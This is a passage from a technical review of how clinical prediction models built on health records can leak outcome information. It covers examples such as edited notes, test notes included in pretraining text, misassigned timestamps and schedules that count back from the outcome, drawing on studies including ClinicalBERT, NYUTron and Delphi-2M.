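Copying causes a similar problem. Doctors often start a note by copying the previous one, so old text can remain after it has stopped being true. New text can also end up under an old heading. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) reports that hospitals commonly summarise a patient's state in an ongoing document that eventually becomes the discharge summary. If a doctor changes "chest pain, cause unclear" to "chest pain from a torn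 aorta" in the opening section, the account of the patient's arrival contains a diagnosis that nobody had made on arrival.

### What one sentence can reveal

These invented sentences show how much the leaks can differ:

| Sentence | Kind of note | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pronounced dead at 03:40." | Discharge summary | The patient died |
| "See Dr Lee in clinic in two weeks." | Discharge summary | The patient survived |
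| "Family meeting held, daughter flying in tonight." | Nursing note | Staff probably expect a death |
| "Looks worse than his numbers, repeat lactate at six." | Progress note | The doctor is worried |

A filter that deletes words such as "dead" would catch only the first sentence. It would miss the clinic appointment, which implies that the patient survived, because doctors don't book appointments for patients who have died. Staff wrote the last two sentences before the outcome, so a strict time limit would keep them, but a model that uses them may only be repeating what the staff already think.

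Older text models counted words and ignored their order. Most of the models below build on BERT, a language model that learns from context. During pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words in a large amount of text. During fine-tuning, researchers then train it to predict outcomes using notes for which the outcomes are known. A model trained this way can learn to distinguish a family meeting in intensive care from a family history of asthma.

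### Predicting readmission from discharge summaries

*ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) pretrained BERT on notes from MIMIC-III and fine-tuned it to predict readmission within 30 days. The data covered 34,560 patients, with 2,963 admissions that led to a readmission and 42,358 that did not.

BERT can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The researchers therefore split each patient's notes into n pieces, scored each piece and combined the scores:

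P(readmission) = (P_max + P_mean · n/2) / (1 + n/2)

The highest score and the average count equally when a record has 2 pieces, but with 20 pieces the average counts ten times as much as the highest score. This makes a long record less likely to get a high score by chance, which could happen in the sepsis evaluations.

ClinicalBERT had an AUROC of 0.714 on discharge summaries. On notes from early in the stay, its AUROC was 0.674 with a cut-off of 24 to 48 hours and 0.672 with a cut-off of 48 to 72 hours. The cut-offs are ranges because, according to Huang and colleagues, the notes in MIMIC-III have no timestamps. The gap of about 0.04 is only a rough estimate of what the discharge summary adds, because the scores varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs and the early test excluded patients who went home before the cut-off.

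A model that predicts readmission at discharge can fairly use the discharge summary, because any readmission comes later. Using the summary to predict death in the same stay would be unfair, because the patient has already died or survived by the time the doctor finishes it. Huang and colleagues excluded stays that ended in death. Otherwise, the model could have ruled out readmission from any summary that recorded a death.

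Even when a model uses the discharge summary to predict readmission, the summary has to be available at discharge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may write it after the patient has left, when it is too late to change the discharge plan. A summary finished several days late could mention that the patient had been readmitted.

A live test avoids this problem because the model can read only the notes that exist when it makes its prediction. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The researchers pretrained a BERT model called NYUTron on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients, then fine-tuned it on discharge notes to predict readmission within 30 days. From January to April 2022, it scored each discharge note when the doctor signed it. Of 29,286 stays,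 3,271 were followed by a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron flagged 82.3 percent of these, and about one in five of the patients it flagged were readmitted. Its AUROC was 0.787, close to the 0.80 it had reached on stored notes from the second half of 2021.

NYUTron's live score still includes readmissions that doctors had arranged themselves and didn't need a model to predict. Six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that the model had correctly predicted and found that only 61 were unplanned. The model had given the planned ones an average readmission probability of 82 percent, compared with 32 percent for the unplanned ones. The most likely explanation is that many discharge notes mention the plan, such as "returns 14 March for second cycle of chemotherapy".

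The formula from the hypertension example can be used to estimate how much this could matter. If a third of all readmissions were planned and the model ranked those with an AUROC of 0.95, it would need an AUROC of only about 0.71 for the unplanned ones to reach 0.787 overall. Jiang, Liu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for unplanned readmissions, which are the ones a hospital might prevent. The physicians judged 27 of the 100 readmissions preventable.

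### Predicting death from admission notes

Van Aken and colleagues wanted to predict the outcomes of hospital stays from what doctors knew at admission. MIMIC-III had few usable admission notes, so they reconstructed them from discharge summaries. With help from clinicians, they kept the sections that would be available at admission, such as the chief complaint, history of the present illness, drugs on admission, allergies and physical examination, and deleted the rest, including the account of the hospital stay. The resulting 48,745 notes averaged about 400 words, and 10.5 percent of the patients had died in hospital.

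Some of the "admission" sections that van Aken and colleagues kept still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", so they added a filter to remove such phrases. The phrases show that doctors had written or edited those sections after the outcome. The filter can't find subtler changes, such as a corrected diagnosis in the history of the present illness. The study did not report the model's score without the filter or with the deleted sections restored, so it does not show how much accuracy the leaks would have added.

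Among models that had not seen the test patients' notes before, their best had an AUROC of 0.840 for predicting death in hospital. A much simpler model that counted words reached 0.79, which they took as a sign that most notes contain clear hints of a raised risk. When doctors examined 20 of the best model's predictions, they found that it did not raise the predicted risk of death in response to life-threatening vital signs, such as a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C). A model that responds to a doctor's description but not to a dangerous measurement would be least useful when the doctor has missed the danger.

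The researchers also asked the model to predict the patient's diagnosis codes at discharge, and found that the admission text already mentioned most of them. Many were chronic diseases, and others were diagnoses from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.871 for diagnoses that the text mentioned and 0.824 for those it did not. The second figure better measures prediction, because a doctor could find the mentioned diagnoses by reading the note.

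NYUTron predicted death in hospital from genuine admission notes with an AUROC of 0.949, much higher than van Aken and colleagues reported. The two results are not comparable because their study covered intensive-care patients, while NYUTron's data came from whole hospitals where only about 2 percent of patients died. A model can more easily distinguish a dying patient from one recovering from routine surgery than from another patient in intensive care.

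NYUTron also did about 7 points better than a model that used the hospital department and 12 measurements, such as heart rate and blood tests. But the simpler model had no information on ventilation, level of consciousness or advanced cancer, all of which would normally be in an admission note, so the difference doesn't prove that the notes helped by conveying doctors' worries.

Genuine admission notes may also contain later information. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested NYUTron's successor, Lang1, on MIMIC-III as well as on New York data. For MIMIC-III, it excluded admission notes written more than 120 hours after the patient arrived. The average stay in that sample was about eight days, and the limit still allows a note from the fifth day, so a model that reads such a note is not making its prediction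 at admission.

The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.959 on New York notes from 2024. DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model 671 times as large, reached 0.942 without fine-tuning, but only 0.604 to 0.711 on the other four tasks, which included readmission and length of stay. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that death is the exception because signs of approaching death in notes resemble those in published case reports.

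Some admission notes may also already contain the doctor's prognosis. A model needs no special training to interpret a sentence such as "arrived from hospice, comfort care only." Researchers could test this explanation by deleting such sentences and scoring the notes again. GPT-4o's results count somewhat against it, since its AUROC was at most 0.698 on every task. But the team had to estimate GPT-4o's probabilities from ten answers per question, which is a crude way to rank patients when only 2 percent of them die. Both general-purpose models are also old by late 2026, so newer ones may score differently.

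### Test notes in the training text

A language model may have been pretrained on the test patients' notes. This can leak the outcome, because a discharge summary often states it in words. A model pretrained on the full summary could learn to associate a particular patient's history with death, and later recognise the same history in the shortened admission note. Researchers may assume that including these notes is harmless because pretraining uses no labels.

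Van Aken and colleagues had an example among the models they compared. Another team had made the model they call DischargeBERT by taking BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical research papers, and pretraining it further on every discharge summary in MIMIC-III, including those in their test set. It had the highest AUROC for death of any model in the comparison:

| Model | Clinical notes in pretraining | AUROC for death |
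|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | None | 0.826 |
| Van Aken and colleagues' model, patient notes only | Training patients' summaries and other public notes | 0.836 |
| DischargeBERT | All summaries, including test patients' | 0.845 |

Clinical text improves a model even when it doesn't include the test notes, as the middle row shows. Prior exposure to the test notes might explain the remaining difference of about 0.01, though the two models were also pretrained differently. For diagnoses and length of stay, DischargeBERT was hardly better than BioBERT. The exposure therefore seems to have had a small effect at most, but van Aken and colleagues were right to mark the result as slightly advantaged. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in their readmission tests by keeping the test patients' notes out of pretraining.

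NYUTron's scores on stored notes are harder to interpret because most of its labelled notes were also in its pretraining text, which ended in May 2020. For readmission, its AUROC was 0.841 on a random sample from the same years as the training data and 0.802 on notes from June to December 2021, which could not have been in that data. Jiang, Liu and colleagues present the drop as evidence that models need testing on later data. The drop could come from changes in patients or in how doctors write, or from testing on notes that were not in the pretraining text, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Lang1's evaluation avoided this overlap because its pretraining notes ended in 2023 and its test notes came from 2024.

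MIMIC is a riskier test set for language models than private notes, because so many developers have used it. GatorTron, which NYUTron's developers used for comparison, also had MIMIC-III notes in its pretraining text, so testing it on MIMIC-III probably means testing it on notes used in its pretraining. PhysioNet requires researchers to sign an agreement before downloading MIMIC, so the notes should not be on the open web. But companies rarely publish a full list of their training text, so an outside researcher cannot rule out that a commercial model was trained on copies. The New York notes were never public, which makes prior exposure an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek R1's score of 0.942.

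### When the order of events is a guess

Other developers leave out the text and train models on the sequence of coded events in a patient's record. Each event, such as an admission, a drug or a high troponin result, becomes one or more tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token from the earlier ones. To estimate a risk, it can generate many possible futures for a patient and count how many include the outcome.

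Such a model depends on the order of events, but many records don't include that order. Suppose a doctor diagnoses diabetes and prescribes metformin for it at the same visit. The database records the date of both entries but not the time. If the software lists the metformin first, the model will learn to predict diabetes from its treatment. It will also score well on test patients whose records have the same ordering, even though their doctors made the diagnosis first.

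*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by predicting each diagnosis only from events with earlier dates. Its model, Delphi-2M, learned from the diagnoses of 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The restriction matters especially for predicting death, because some of the diagnoses came from the death registry. Without it, a cause of death could have appeared in the sequence just before the death itself.

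In *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained a model called ETHOS on MIMIC-IV. They had to choose where to place events with no recorded time. They placed the payment group for each stay after discharge, since hospitals assign it then or later. They placed the first-day SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, immediately after admission to intensive care, although calculating it requires data from the following hours.

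That position looks like a leak, but ETHOS never receives the real score when it makes a prediction at admission. It generates a score s from the patient's history h and then continues from there. Averaged over many generated futures, its estimate is

P(death | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · P(death | h, s)

This prediction is legitimate because it uses only the history h, with the model weighting each possible score by how likely it is given h. The leak would return if someone supplied the real score at admission. ETHOS generated 20 futures per patient, so a patient who died in 3 of them got a risk of 15 percent. Its AUROC was 0.921 for death in hospital and 0.927 for death in intensive care.

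The results for payment groups raise more doubt. ETHOS chose the correct group out of 771 for 84.8 percent of stays, compared with 52 percent for an earlier language model that read discharge notes. Renc and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of events in their data. But hospitals calculate the payment group from diagnosis and procedure codes, which are also among the events ETHOS uses. If a stay's final diagnosis codes come before the discharge token, the model's input contains most of the information needed to calculate the payment group. In that case, a hospital could not reproduce the result at discharge because coders would not have finished their work.

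According to *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), the software that prepares data for ETHOS sorts the events, inserts tokens for the time between them and then deletes the original timestamps. A reviewer who sees only the finished sequences therefore can't tell whether the hospital recorded a time or a programmer assigned it.

### Investigations that span several visits

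In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained Epic's much larger Comet models on 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, Epic's pooled database of records from 310 health systems. In one test, the largest model estimated patients' risk of 18 liver, pancreas, bile-duct and joint diseases at several points in the year before diagnosis. The researchers withheld everything after the start of the visit at which a doctor first recorded the disease, so the model could not see that visit's tests or treatment.

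For most of the diseases, the model gave more than half of the patients at least a 10 percent risk of the correct diagnosis by the last prediction, and more than a quarter of them weeks earlier. But these diseases often take several visits to diagnose, and a scan or specialist referral from an earlier visit remains in the data and shows what the doctor suspected. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish early detection from an investigation already in progress.

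The results are consistent with the model picking up either symptoms or doctors' test orders. For acute pancreatitis, which comes on suddenly, the model was hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis. It flagged slower diseases such as cancer and chronic viral hepatitis much earlier. When a disease develops slowly, both symptoms and test orders have more time to appear in the record before diagnosis. Stopping each patient's record at the first relevant test or referral, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

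Comet predicted length of stay from the patient's history, the type of admission, the department, the complaint and the "documented primary diagnosis". If that was the final diagnosis and not the doctor's first impression, the model had information that was not available at admission. The competing models received it too, so the comparison between them is fair, but every model's errors may be smaller than they would be in live use.

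Delphi-2M's average AUROC fell from 0.76 with no gap between the last input and the diagnosis to 0.70 with a gap of ten years. Its developers note that predictions of the next diagnosis often reflect an acute illness, or doctors refining a diagnosis over weeks or months. A ten-year gap removes nearly all of these short-term effects, so most of the model's accuracy must come from longer-lasting patterns such as chronic disease.

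### Where a record came from

The source of a record can also leak information, even when every date is correct. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records, registries and volunteers' self-reports, but it does not have every source for every person. If someone's hospital records are missing, so are the diseases that only hospitals diagnose, and the person looks healthier than they are. A single hospital diagnosis shows that a person's hospital records are available, so a model can learn to predict more hospital diagnoses for that person.

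Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned this pattern. For diseases recorded only in hospitals, it predicted rates about ten times as high in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia (blood infection), which hospitals diagnose in 93 percent of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high. Part of the difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. The researchers concluded that some of it was an artefact of how UK Biobank assembled its data, but did not measure how much.

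Delphi-2M was also tested on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the source effect is harmless. The Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, so the model may have raised its predictions for almost everyone with a recorded illness. That would make the predicted rates too high but barely change the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC.

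Shmatko and colleagues found another such leak before training the model and removed it. UK Biobank recruited living people, most of them aged 40 to 70, so nobody in the data died before joining. The study recorded each person's weight, smoking and drinking at recruitment. A model could therefore have used the presence of these entries, whatever they contained, as a sign that death had become possible. To prevent this, the team randomly shifted the entries' dates to between 20 years earlier and 40 years later. They accept that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight in the model.

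## Which data may a model use at the moment of prediction?

A final diagnosis code and an admission note that a doctor edited later can both leak the outcome, because the database gives them a time before anyone could have read them. Developers can prevent this by deciding, before they train a model, when it will make its predictions and which data will exist by then. Hospital timestamps make this hard to do, and even a model that uses only data available at prediction time can still depend on what doctors already suspect.

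### Four quantities to define

The prediction time, t, is the moment when the model must make its prediction. The model's inputs come from the observation window, the period of length w before t. An outcome counts if it occurs within the horizon, a period of length h. The gap is an excluded period of length g between t and the start of the horizon.

Each item i in the record also has an event time eᵢ, when something happened to the patient, and an availability time aᵢ, when a model running live could first have read about it. The inputs at time t are then

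X(t) = { i : eᵢ > t − w and aᵢ < t }

and, for an outcome that occurs at time T, the label is

Y(t) = 1 if t + g < T ≤ t + g + h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a sepsis model runs at noon with a 24-hour observation window, a 2-hour gap and a 12-hour horizon. It uses data from noon the day before up to the time it runs, and a patient counts as a case if sepsis begins after 2 p.m. and no later than 2 a.m. The gap is there because staff need time to act on a warning.

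A patient who becomes septic at 1 p.m. falls in the gap. Counting that patient as a non-case penalises the model for correctly giving a high score. Excluding the patient avoids this, but the results then describe a group that nobody could have identified at noon. Researchers have to choose one approach, and should report which they chose and how many patients it affected.

Studies use the term "prediction window" inconsistently. *Assessment of prediction tasks and time window selection in temporal modeling* (Pungitore and Subbian) reviewed 92 studies that applied neural networks to health records. The term meant the horizon in 48 of them, the gap in 21 and both in 8, and the reviewers could not tell what it meant in the other 15. A "12-hour prediction window" could therefore mean that a model predicts sepsis within the next 12 hours or sepsis at least 12 hours away.

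### One blood test, several timestamps

A single lactate test can have six different times:

- The event time is when the patient's lactate rose. Nobody observes this, so the collection time is the closest approximation.
- The order time is when a doctor requested the test.
- The collection time is when a nurse drew the blood.
- The result time is when the laboratory released the value. There may be a preliminary result and a later, validated one.
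- The charting time is when someone entered or confirmed the information in the record.
- The storage time is when the entry reached the database that the model reads.

A live model can read a laboratory order as soon as the database stores it, but it can read the result only after the laboratory releases it. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* advises developers to use the time a result entered the system for a model's inputs, and the collection time for outcomes calculated from laboratory results. A positive blood culture result often arrives more than a day after the nurse draws the blood, so using the collection time for inputs would often give the model the result more than a day early.

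Times that people enter by hand are less reliable. The same tutorial describes a nurse who carries out a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, while the software fills in the planned time of 8:00, so the database shows the entry three and a half hours before it was made. A column in which most times fall exactly on the hour is a warning sign. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in drug records, where staff may chart a dose given at 10:17 against the 10:00 order.

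If an entry has a date but no time, the cautious choice is to place it at the end of the day. Some developers instead use a typical time, such as noon for drugs that doctors mostly order in the morning, but this can make afternoon orders available to the model before they were placed. Another option is to withhold entries for a fixed period. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes a model that estimates intensive-care patients' blood results hour by hour. Its developers withheld all blood gas and metabolic results from the current hour and the one before, because the laboratory might not have returned them yet.

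### Choosing the data, step by step

The definitions lead to a procedure that developers can follow before training:

1. Decide which decision the model will support, and when someone will make it. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome* describes a model for planning rehabilitation when patients with this nerve disorder leave hospital. Because it makes its prediction at discharge, it can legitimately use whether a patient needed a ventilator during the stay. In a model that runs at admission, the same input would be a leak.
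2. Fix the prediction times without reference to the outcome. They could be 12 hours after admission, every six hours, or whenever a nurse records vital signs. Ganatra and colleagues reviewed ten models built on a children's intensive-care database and found that one, which predicted death, had no defined prediction time at all.
3. Admit only items whose availability time is earlier than the prediction time. If a model runs when a nurse inserts a urinary catheter, it can't use the total number of days the catheter will stay in. A model that runs daily can use the number of days so far.
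4. Apply the same rules to patients with and without the outcome, including the rules for who enters the study. Excluding patients who died, or selecting heart patients by their discharge codes, uses information from the end of the stay.
5. Count outcomes only after the gap, and stop making predictions for a patient once the outcome has occurred.

Researchers often break the third rule. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias for their inputs, mainly because they used values that staff could know only after the prediction time. Seven final models included the total time a patient had a catheter. In one study, that time was 21 days for patients with an infection and 7 days for the others.

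Developers can check their software by processing a finished stay twice, once with the whole record supplied at once and once with data added step by step, as it would have arrived. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* recommends this test because the two runs should give identical inputs at every prediction time. If they differ, the software has let later data into earlier predictions. The test works only if the availability times are correct. If every blood result has its collection time instead, both runs will contain the same error and agree.

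### One evening on a ward

An invented case shows how the rules work. A doctor begins a note about a feverish patient at 20:00 and orders a lactate test at 20:40. A nurse draws the blood at 20:50, and the doctor orders antibiotics at 21:00. At 21:15, a model predicts whether the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next six hours, with no gap between the time of prediction and the start of that window.

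| Item | Times | Can the model use it at 21:15? |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate order | 20:40 | Yes |
| Antibiotic order | 21:00 | Yes |
| Lactate result | Blood drawn 20:50, result 21:30 | No |
| Doctor's note | Begun 20:00, signed 23:30 | Only text saved before 21:15, if the live system can read unsigned notes |
| Patient meets the sepsis criteria | 23:00 | No, this is the outcome |
| Sepsis code | Nine days later | No |

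A filter based on collection time would wrongly include the lactate result, because the sample was collected at 20:50, before the prediction at 21:15. The note is harder to handle because a research database usually contains only the signed version, which may describe events up to 23:30. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) says that researchers must verify that each note they use was written before the prediction time. If they can't recover the text as it stood at 21:15, they have to leave this note out. The code became available nine days too late, and using it would be the same mistake that Ramadan and colleagues found in 37 published studies.

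If the model gives the patient a high score at 21:15 and the patient meets the criteria at 23:00, an evaluation would record a correct warning 105 minutes in advance. But the doctor had ordered the lactate test 35 minutes before the model ran, and the antibiotics 15 minutes before. Both orders were available at 21:15, so a correct time limit does not exclude them, and the model's input therefore reflects the doctor's suspicion.

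Adding a gap does not solve this. With a one-hour gap, outcomes count from 22:15, so the patient is still a case and both orders are still inputs. A two-hour gap would exclude this patient but not one with the same orders who met the criteria at 23:30. To learn whether the model can warn of sepsis before clinicians recognize it, researchers have to test predictions made before the first order, which is at 20:40 in this example. Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's first sepsis model this way. Even a prediction at 20:30 might be too late, because the note begun at 20:00 could already mention a possible infection.

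### Counting back from the outcome

Researchers often choose prediction times by counting back from the outcome, for example to 24 hours before each death. This is convenient because every patient who died contributes an example with the same amount of warning. But nobody on a ward knows which patients are 24 hours from death, so a hospital could not run the model on that schedule.

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured the effect in MIMIC-III data. They first trained and tested a model to predict death using 49,909 admissions, with each prediction made 24 hours before the patient died or went home. Its AUROC was 0.963. The task was easy because patients generally look well the day before they go home and very ill the day before they die. The test left out the days when the two groups were hard to tell apart.

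The researchers then tested models that made repeated predictions, starting 12 hours after admission. A model trained on that schedule had an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.831 for one trained on times counted back from the end of the stay. The model with an AUROC of 0.963 made one prediction per patient, while the model with an AUROC of 0.882 made many, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the inflation.

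Their experiment on low blood potassium gives a clearer estimate. A model trained and tested 12 hours before each potassium test had an AUROC of 0.897. When they ran the same kind of model every 12 hours from admission, its AUROC was 0.740, so counting back from the test had inflated the AUROC by 0.157. A model trained on this realistic schedule reached 0.829.

Part of that drop may come from how Sherman and colleagues assigned labels. If a patient had no new potassium test by the end of the 12 hours, they used the most recent earlier result as the label. The realistic test therefore differed from the other one in its labels as well as its timing. Some of those earlier results would also have been among the model's inputs, which would make the 0.829 easier to reach.

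Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, did a similar comparison for sepsis, using 19,976 admissions from one area of Denmark. They trained five kinds of model on each of four schedules. These are the AUROCs of the best model for each:

| When the model made predictions | AUROC | Sepsis examples to others |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before sepsis, or at a random time for other patients | 0.906 | 1 to 15 |
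| Every 6 hours | 0.756 | 1 to 750 |
| Every 6 hours once there were signs of organ damage | 0.747 | 1 to 483 |
| Whenever staff did an early-warning assessment | 0.779 | 1 to 244 |

Counting back from sepsis onset raised the best AUROC by 0.13 to 0.16. Under the other schedules, models predicted sepsis at any time in the next 12 hours. Some of those predictions were made shortly before onset, which should have made the task easier, but a septic patient's earlier hours counted as examples without sepsis, which made it harder.

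The last column shows a second kind of inflation that the AUROC does not reflect. A model that flags 80 percent of sepsis examples and 10 percent of non-sepsis examples would have a positive predictive value of 35 percent on the first schedule but about 1 percent on the second.

The amount of inflation also depended on the algorithm. A method that combines many randomised decision trees had the highest AUROC when Lauritsen and colleagues counted back from onset (0.906) and the lowest when the models ran every six hours (0.566). Logistic regression fell only from 0.752 to 0.703. A developer who chose an algorithm with the unrealistic test would have picked the worst one for predictions every six hours. The model trained by counting back also treated high blood oxygen as a sign of coming sepsis. The researchers call this wrong and suspect that the choice of times caused it.

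Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call this problem temporal bias and illustrate it with childbirth. They trained models on insurance claims from three months before each delivery, when the women were about six months pregnant, and on claims from matched women who did not give birth. They then used the models to predict from January claims who would give birth that year. Performance fell sharply, because a woman who gives birth in December is not yet pregnant in January. A recurrent neural network outperformed logistic regression on the case-control test but not on the January test, where it did worse. Models trained on January claims scored between the case-control models' results on the two tests.

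Yuan and colleagues also estimated how far temporal bias had exaggerated the link between heart attacks and a blood protein called lipoprotein(a). The original study had measured the protein in heart-attack patients only when they arrived at hospital. Nobody knows their earlier levels, so the team simulated several possibilities. If the protein had risen gradually, a study that measured people beforehand would have found an association only 17 to 64 percent as large as the reported one. If it had jumped early and then stayed high, the figure would have been 81 to nearly 100 percent. The inflation could therefore be large or close to zero, and the original data can't show which.

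### Cutting some stays short

Counting from admission does not help if researchers cut off the records only of patients with the outcome, because the length of the record then reveals the label. Lasko and colleagues warn about this careless sampling.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, report how this happened at Duke University's hospitals. Their neural network predicted whether a child would develop sepsis within the next six hours. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on the original test set and 0.937 on data from the following 18 months. When the team ran it on current patients, without showing the results to their care staff, it produced about 30 alarms a day instead of the expected 2. Almost every child in the emergency department set off an alarm within an hour of arriving.

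In the training data, the team had cut off each septic child's record when the child met the sepsis criteria. This reduced the average length of those records from 459.6 to 39.6 hours, while the other children's records averaged 77.3 hours. The software padded short records with zeros to 168 hours, and the network's layer normalisation step gave records with more zeros a lower average. The network learned to associate short records with sepsis, but in live use every patient has a short record on arrival.

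Testing on later data did not reveal the problem because Tang and colleagues had cut those records in the same way. When they removed layer normalisation and retrained the model, its AUROC fell by 0.154 to 0.782, and they concluded that the leak had inflated the original figure. The drop may somewhat overstate the leak's effect, because layer normalisation also helps networks to train and they kept the other settings unchanged.

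A fixed schedule and horizon would remove this clue. If a model runs ten hours after each admission, every child has ten hours of data whether or not sepsis follows, so a short record no longer identifies a septic child.

### How accuracy falls as the gap grows

If a model mainly detects an investigation that doctors have already begun, its accuracy should fall when researchers remove the data closest to the diagnosis. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, tested this with the diagnosis codes of 6.2 million Danish patients, of whom 23,985 developed pancreatic cancer. Their best model predicted cancer within three years with an AUROC of 0.879. They then retrained it without the codes from the last months before each cancer diagnosis:

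| Codes excluded before diagnosis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

About two-thirds of the drop came from the last three months, probably because patients with cancer received many more codes then. Together they received about 31,800 codes a month, compared with 9,000 a month in the three months before and 6,400 a month in the half-year before that. Many of the late codes probably came from doctors investigating symptoms. Placido and colleagues note that some, such as a code for an unspecified digestive tumour, might be another name for the cancer.

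The AUROC understates how much the late codes improved predictions for the patients with the highest scores. Among the 1,000 highest-risk patients per million, the model found cancer at 104.7 times the rate expected by chance when it used all the codes, and at 47.6 times when the last three months were excluded. A hospital would invite these patients for scans, so a screening programme planned on the first figure would find fewer than half the expected cancers if the late codes were missing.

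This exclusion differs slightly from a gap as defined above, because Placido and colleagues counted back from the diagnosis, while a hospital can only count forward from the day it runs the model. A three-month forward gap would keep all the codes available on that day and ignore cancers that doctors diagnosed in the following three months.

A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model relied on doctors' suspicions. In all 14 studies in Pungitore and Subbian's review that compared gaps by AUROC, longer gaps lowered it. This would happen even with a model that used only physiology, because early disease leaves fewer signs. A steep drop followed by a plateau, as in the Danish data, more strongly suggests an investigation. Ganatra and colleagues describe a model that predicts blood clots in children with catheters. Its AUROC was the same 72 hours before staff recognised the clot as it was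 24 hours before, so the model probably relied more on lasting risk factors than on a developing illness or the response to it.

Gap experiments are uncommon in cancer prediction. *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records*, a 2025 review, found that researchers rarely tested a range of time windows. Excluding recent data can also remove useful information. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends repeating analyses of clinical notes without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, but warns that for patients who die, a useful mismatch between the notes and the patient's measurements is most likely in those hours.

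### Why "no time machine" is not enough

The antibiotic order at 21:00 makes the model's 21:15 warning nearly useless to the doctor who placed the order, even though the model followed the usual advice not to use information from the future. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* therefore asks developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. It treats leakage as a matter of trade-offs and accepts that some leakage can be appropriate.

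In their ordinary senses, the three words raise different questions about the patient on the ward. Cadence is about when and how often the model runs. A model that runs only at 20:00 never receives the two orders, while one that runs every 15 minutes receives both. Perspective is about who reads the score. The doctor learns nothing from it, but a nurse monitoring several wards from another building may not know about the antibiotics. Applicability is about which patients and decisions the prediction is meant for. If the prediction is meant to prompt treatment, the hospital could stop scoring patients once they have antibiotics.

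Researchers disagree about whether to call available but redundant data "leakage". Lasko and colleagues define a leak as information in the training data that would be absent when the model is used, so the antibiotic order would not count as one. But they also list treatment for the condition, and signs that are already clinically obvious, as subtler leaks. Later in the paper, they point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and they see no reason a model should not use such information too.

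*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* counts it as label leakage when a model predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator after the family has decided to end treatment, even though the disconnection comes before the death. The tutorial's remedy is to count contact with palliative care as an outcome as well as death, so that the model has to make its prediction before that contact.

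The narrow definition has the advantage that anyone with accurate timestamps can check it. Under the broad definition, the same column may count as leakage for the doctor but not for the nurse, and deleting it may remove information the nurse needs. But a hospital that buys a model for its high AUROC gains little if the alerts repeat its doctors' orders, and a model that passes the timestamp check could give the hospital false confidence.

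The disagreement mainly affects the remedy. Someone who uses the narrow definition will keep the antibiotic column and measure how much the score adds to what staff already know, while someone who uses the broad one will delete the column or move the prediction time. Measuring what the score adds is necessary either way, because deleting the column doesn't remove the doctor's suspicion from the data. A worried doctor may also ask for vital signs every hour instead of every four hours, and a model can learn from that change too.

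## How can developers and reviewers find these shortcuts?

No single test finds every trace of clinicians' decisions in a model, so developers and reviewers need several. The table shows ratings of how often eight methods reveal information from the future, clinicians' suspicion and the treatment paradox. The ratings are rough judgements based on individual cases, not on a head-to-head comparison.

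| Method | Information from the future | Clinicians' suspicion | Treatment paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing very high accuracy | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Models built on one feature or class | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Removing groups of features | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Reading an interpretable model | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Feature-attribution scores | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
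| Scoring before clinicians act | Sometimes | Often | No |
| Clinician review of each variable | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Silent live running | Often | Rarely | No |

### Testing accuracy with fewer features

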